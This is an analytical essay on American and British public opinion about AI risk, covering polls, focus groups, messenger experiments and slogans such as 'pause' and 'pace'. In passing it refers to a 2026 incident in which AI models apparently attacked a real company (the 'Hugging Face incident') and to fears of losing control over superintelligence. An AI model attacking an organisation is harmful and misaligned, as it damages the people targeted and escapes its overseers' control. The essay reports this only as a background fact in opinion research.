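| Reason to believe in catastrophic risk | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Argument about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanizing |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

Any of these changes could have helped, and Engagious may also have learned from the first round. It did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade. Focus groups are small, and the published summary omits the number of participants and the size of the effect. The result is promising, but to confirm it, researchers would need to randomly assign people to hear the company heads' warnings, the incident, both or neither, and keep the rest of the script the same.

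News of incidents doesn't automatically turn the public against AI, either. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. If anything, AI had become slightly more popular after a summer in which models had attacked a real company. The change is small, and people can like a technology while fearing what it might do later, so this doesn't contradict the dial tests. But playing a five-minute account to a captive audience is very different from publishing a news story that most people never read.

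### Trust in AI companies

One simple explanation for the conservatives' reaction would be that few people trust technology executives. In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of American adults had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest figure for any group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

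But Republicans were the most trusting political group in Gallup's survey, at 35%, even after falling six points. If general trust in business determined how people responded to the warnings, conservatives should have been more receptive to Musk, Altman and Amodei. Perhaps they trusted businesses to use AI well and so saw no need to worry, or they disliked these particular men. Engagious presented the three together, so the dial tests can't separate reactions to Musk, who campaigned for Trump, from reactions to the other two.

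Some polls make the hostility look greater through their wording. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably in July 2026, and 23% favourably. The same share, 65%, agreed with a more loaded statement, that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products". This statement combines several accusations, so someone who agrees with one may accept the rest. Navigator is a progressive polling project, and the statement reads like a campaign advertisement.

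Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked more directly about regulatory capture. In June, 1,690 adults were asked about the main purpose of the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of these, 43% said it was to benefit the companies, 9% said it was to protect the public, 15% said the companies were equally motivated by both, and 33% weren't sure. The options gave a short reason for each view, so the question was reasonably fair to both sides. The suspicion that Andreessen and Sacks express is therefore common, though not quite held by a majority.

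Andreessen and Sacks use the charge to argue against regulation, but most Americans draw a different conclusion and want the government to regulate. In the Verasight poll, 49% said the government should have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and 16% preferred the companies. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% of 1,007 likely voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Respondents also favored required review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for AI safety and used an opt-in panel, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the margins are wide.

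A company head who asks for regulation can therefore fail as a messenger and still find that the audience agrees with the request.

### Does the messenger matter?

Few experiments vary who delivers a warning about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one or none. The message came from either a scientist or a journalist. People then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist, and the positive one raised them by about 20 points in both cases. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the study's many outcomes, whether people preferred a fridge with AI.

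This is good evidence that the content mattered far more than the choice between these two messengers. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the authority of science. Neither messenger had a product to sell, and the subject was energy use rather than catastrophe, so the study can't show how people react when a company head says his own product might kill them.

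An experiment in China did include AI companies. In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang showed 635 adults a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI (*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Participants then rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI, among other things. Zhang's public description of the data gives no results. With about 106 people per source, a difference between sources of less than roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale would be hard to tell from chance, assuming a typical spread of answers.

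Older studies offer only hints about whether the speaker matters. The 2018 experiment on the arms race quoted Musk in one article and Hawking in another, but the two men also said different things, so the effect of the speaker can't be separated from that of the message. Expert opinion did poorly in AI Impacts' study, which suggests that scientists can't simply replace company heads as messengers, though the low figure in that text may explain the result.

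*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* found that Americans rate AI scientists worse than other scientists, but its full title describes views of AI science as "less politicized" than views of climate science or science in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that about 85% of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. The parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Some people may therefore distrust a scientist who warns about AI, even if they already consider it risky.

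Doctors, teachers and clergy might be more effective messengers for people who distrust both companies and scientists. The British charity Climate Outreach studies which messengers different groups trust on climate change and trains those messengers. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by someone who works in non-profit communications, reports finding no organisation that does this for AI safety.

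Pope Leo XIV is the most prominent religious figure to warn about AI so far. In May 2026 he issued a manifesto that called for robust regulation of AI and urged developers to work for the common good rather than profit (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*). There are 1.4 billion Catholics, but Brookings' *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* considers it unclear how much his comments will affect governments and businesses. He presented the manifesto at the Vatican alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*). Some Catholics may have taken Olah's presence as a sign that even AI developers are worried, and others as a sign that the companies had influenced the pope.

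## Pause, ban and pace: slogans that ask for a policy

Pope Leo called for robust regulation of AI, a phrase that could cover almost any rule. "Pause AI" and "ban superintelligence" are more specific because they name a policy as well as a danger. Pollsters can ask whether people support that policy, and opponents can point to its drawbacks.

The demand for a pause became famous in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 33,700 people signed. Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys Americans about AI, describes them as experts, although anyone could sign. Yudkowsky refused to because he thought its demands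 were too weak. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

Protest groups put their demands in their names. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands that spring, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to build them safely. Stop AI, a California group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than people.

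In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a narrower statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

By July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Dario Amodei adopted the wording. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait before using a much stronger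 model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

| Demand | What would stop or slow down | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | Until developers know how to build them safely |
| Stop AI | Development of AI smarter than people | Permanently |
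| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing at first, since the tools for slowing down don't exist yet | Not specified |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Use of each much stronger model to build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days each time |

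"Pace" sounds milder than "pause", but it could slow development more. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months, or six in three years. If it pauses once for six months and then carries on as before, it will produce five. If it has to wait three months after every model, each cycle takes nine months and it will produce only four. (Amodei's rule would probably have a smaller effect than this, because people could still work on the next model during the wait.)

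The October 2025 statement would let companies keep today's chatbots and improve them up to a point. Somebody would have to decide where that point was before a company passed it, which is hard because nobody can predict exactly how capable a training run will make a model. The limit in the 2023 letter was also vague, and many cheap models have since overtaken GPT-4. The ban in the 2025 statement would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence, so the wording of an opinion poll could affect whether the ban ended.

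### Innovation and overregulation

People who oppose slowing AI down have slogans too. Marc Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could save people who would otherwise die. At the Paris summit in 2025, JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Opponents of state AI laws complain of a "patchwork" of 50 different sets of rules.

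Andreessen is right that delay can do harm. If AI will produce a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, a six-month pause would lead to 50,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 160,000. Someone who thinks that chance is 5% will probably find such a small reduction easy to believe. But a pause might not lower the chance at all if researchers made no progress on safety in the meantime, or if a less careful developer ignored it.

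Few Americans think the government has regulated AI too much. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Among the 84 people with a very positive view of AI, 4% said too much and 53% said about the right amount. When the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters several approaches that June, the least popular was overriding state laws, which is the usual remedy for a "patchwork" of state laws.

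### How wording changed support in 2023

YouGov asked Americans about the proposed pause in three slightly different ways soon after the letter appeared. Support ranged from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23%. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

Rethink Priorities had tried to make its question more neutral. In one version, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, which may have made people feel they ought to agree. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed.

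The added disagreement can't easily explain the whole gap, because one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still got 60% support and 21% opposition. Compared with that version, support in the later survey was 9 points lower, opposition was 4 points higher, and the share who took neither side was 5 points higher. A clearly marked neutral option could have drawn some of the people who took neither side. The samples also differed, since Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 people through Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. People weren't randomly assigned to one survey or the other, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap came from the wording.

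Reversing a question can also change the result. In a 2023 survey by Sentience Institute, 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the question was about opposing such regulation, 37% opposed it, so at most 63% can have supported it. This is probably because some people agree with almost any statement in a survey.

Sentience Institute cites two versions of an AI Policy Institute question about the speed of AI development. In both, 72% preferred to slow it down, but the share who wanted to speed it up was 8% in the short version and 15% in the longer, more detailed one. The extra detail seems to have led some undecided people to favor speeding up without reducing support for a slowdown.

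Sentience Institute's survey found 69% in favour of a six-month pause on AI development and 63% in favour of banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. But 72% supported a global ban on robot-human hybrids, a term the survey didn't define. Many people seem ready to ban whatever sounds like science fiction, so the 63% may not reflect a considered opinion about AI.

### Slower, but not stopped

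AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

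This result doesn't depend much on whether people can say they are unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey with a "not sure" option, in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was almost the same as in the September poll, while support for the other two opinions was lower. That share has probably risen since 2023, when Sentience Institute found 49%, with a similar share undecided.

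But people who think AI is developing too fast may not want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac University Poll that month, which offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

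A year earlier, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, found that just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. That is roughly twice the 30% who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac University Poll, though "until proven safe" is, if anything, a stricter condition than "until their safety can be evaluated". The public may have changed its mind, but the different answer options are a simpler explanation, because people who want AI to slow down may say yes to a pause if nothing milder is available. If so, a yes-or-no question about a pause in September 2026 could have found anywhere from 30% to 77% support, depending on how many of those who preferred a slowdown would have accepted a pause.

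People who want a brief delay and people who want an indefinite halt can both support the slogan "pause", because it doesn't specify a length. They would probably disagree once a government had to choose a date for the pause to end.

The narrower demand about superintelligence also has majority support. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In the same survey, 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

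The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette also ran this survey and published it under its own name. It isn't clear whether a client paid for it. The question was about companies, so some of the 58% might accept a superintelligence built by a government. Others might dislike the idea of superintelligence without wanting a law against it. The figure is also lower than the 63% who supported banning smarter-than-human AI in 2023, though the questions are too different to show a fall. Still, there is no sign that three years of warnings made a ban more popular.

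### When the question mentions a cost or a rival

Support for a slowdown might disappear if people thought about what they would lose. The Quinnipiac University Poll partly tested this by asking whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would see a slower pace as a benefit.

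Other polls set caution against something people are more likely to value. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a 2026 survey that gave people a choice between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Two polls mentioned China, whose progress is the most common American argument against slowing down. Balara (2025) summarises one of them, a Fox News poll, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. For the other, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead.

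| Poll | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require safety standards even if they slow AI down: 86% | Oppose this: 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Rutgers University, 2026 | Regulate strictly because of the risks: 59% | Regulate minimally to promote innovation: 25% |
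| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk: 43% | Strict regulation is the bigger risk: 33% |

The more cautious answer won in all four polls, but its lead ranged from 10 to 77 points. Mentioning China can't be the only reason for this variation, since the Fox News question also mentioned China and caution won there by about 60 points. Almost everyone likes the sound of "careful", and the word doesn't commit anyone to a law. In the poll with the smallest lead, people who chose the cautious answer had to accept strict government rules and the possibility that China would lead because of them, and 23% weren't sure. That question may be the most realistic of the four, because a politician who proposes a pause will have to answer the objection that China would take the lead. These are separate polls with different samples, so they can't show how much support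 the mention of China removes.

None of the four questions included a personal downside, such as a delayed cure for a relative's illness or a less capable AI assistant at work.

### A choice between sets of rules

A real law settles several questions at once. The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* came closer to this than an ordinary poll. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal combined three features at random:

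- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the proposals' features were random, the researchers could work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

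The purpose had the largest effect. People picked safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. These figures understate the preference, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so half of them had to win whatever people thought. In the pairs that set safety against innovation, safety must have won about

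(0.56 − 3/7 × 0.5) / (4/7) ≈ 0.6

of the time. The same calculation suggests that government rules beat company rules, and international rules beat national ones, only about 53% of the time.

Three in five is a clear majority, but well below the four in five who chose careful development in the Fox News poll. People in the experiment had two other features to weigh, and the main results include those who failed an attention check. Anyone who clicks at random pulls the result towards 50%.

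The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Left-wing and right-wing people didn't differ in which rules they preferred. When the subject was the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and company rules.

People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This is awkward for campaigners who want a worldwide pause, because China and the United States are the two countries that a treaty to slow AI down would need most.

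Support for safety also doesn't amount to support for stopping AI, because every proposal was a plan to regulate it and none included a delay or a ban. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people seem to have supported almost any regulation, even if they disliked some of its details.

### Five messages in Britain

*What the UK public thinks about AI*, the report of the UK Compass study, describes a national dial test. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed a weighted sample of 2,774 British adults in December 2025. People rated the persuasiveness of five recorded messages from 0 to 100 while they listened and again after some thought.

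In the ratings people gave on reflection, the highest score (75.4) went to a message that AI companies should get creators' consent and pay them before using their work. While people were listening, the line "that's not progress; it's robbery" raised the average by 11.6 points in eight seconds. A message proposing an independent regulator with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems scored 72.7, and one demanding that workers and unions have a say in decisions scored 72.2.

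The other two messages are closer to the slogans in the argument over a pause. One, about making Britain a leader in trusted AI through an "agile, pro-innovation approach", scored highest of the five after ten seconds, at 62.5. But it scored lowest on reflection, at 67.1, with 71.5 among Conservative voters and 59.3 among Green voters. The other, about keeping AI under human control and building safeguards against "runaway risks", had the lowest score both at the start, at 53.9, and at the end of the recording, though many people found it more persuasive once they had thought about it. One woman in a focus group said of AI that people could "just turn it off".

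The regulator message did better partly because of the remedy it proposed. Ratings rose by 11 to 18 points in each of the researchers' six groups of the public between 30 and 42 seconds, as listeners heard what the regulator would be able to do. Similarly, the American focus groups preferred named measures to "more regulation". The rise also suggests that a power to switch AI off can be popular with people who find talk of losing control far-fetched.

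The researchers conclude that the strongest predictor of success is whether a message names who is responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. That is sensible advice, but five messages on different subjects can't establish it. People may care more about artists' pay than about runaway AI. The researchers also warn that a campaign that sounds like "stop AI" would drive away people who want both AI's benefits and strong rules. This is plausible given the American polls, but the study didn't test it, because none of the five messages called for a pause or a ban.

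The study also compared three versions of a question about regulation. Mentioning Britain's dependence on American technology raised support for regulation by 10 points, and mentioning competition with China raised it by 2. Bringing up China therefore didn't weaken support in Britain, but Americans might react differently, because Britons may not think of their country as one of the competitors.

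### Votes and laws

*What the UK public thinks about AI* says that anxiety about AI "is reshaping the electoral map". Its evidence is that people who have left the Labour Party since the 2024 election are more concerned about AI than those who have stayed. This correlation doesn't show that worry about AI changed their votes, because someone who feels that the government doesn't protect people like them might both abandon Labour and worry about AI. The paper accepts that AI isn't the only reason people are leaving, and that voters don't treat it as a priority in its own right.

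Mousicos similarly suggested that fears about AI could affect November's US midterm elections, but the survey of voters' views on superintelligence didn't measure whether those views would change anyone's vote. Voters who wanted a slowdown also had no obvious party to choose. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

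No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, so he probably wasn't following its advice.

The letter may have had more influence in Brussels. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied with their own open letter. They thought some of the original letter's statements were alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules for the most general models. The Act passed in 2024 with such rules but no pause. Legislators had already had to reconsider their draft because of ChatGPT, so they might well have added the rules without the letter.

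In the United States, people who complained of a "patchwork" of state laws tried to pause the regulation of AI rather than its development. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump used an executive order, which didn't need approval from Congress or the public, to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
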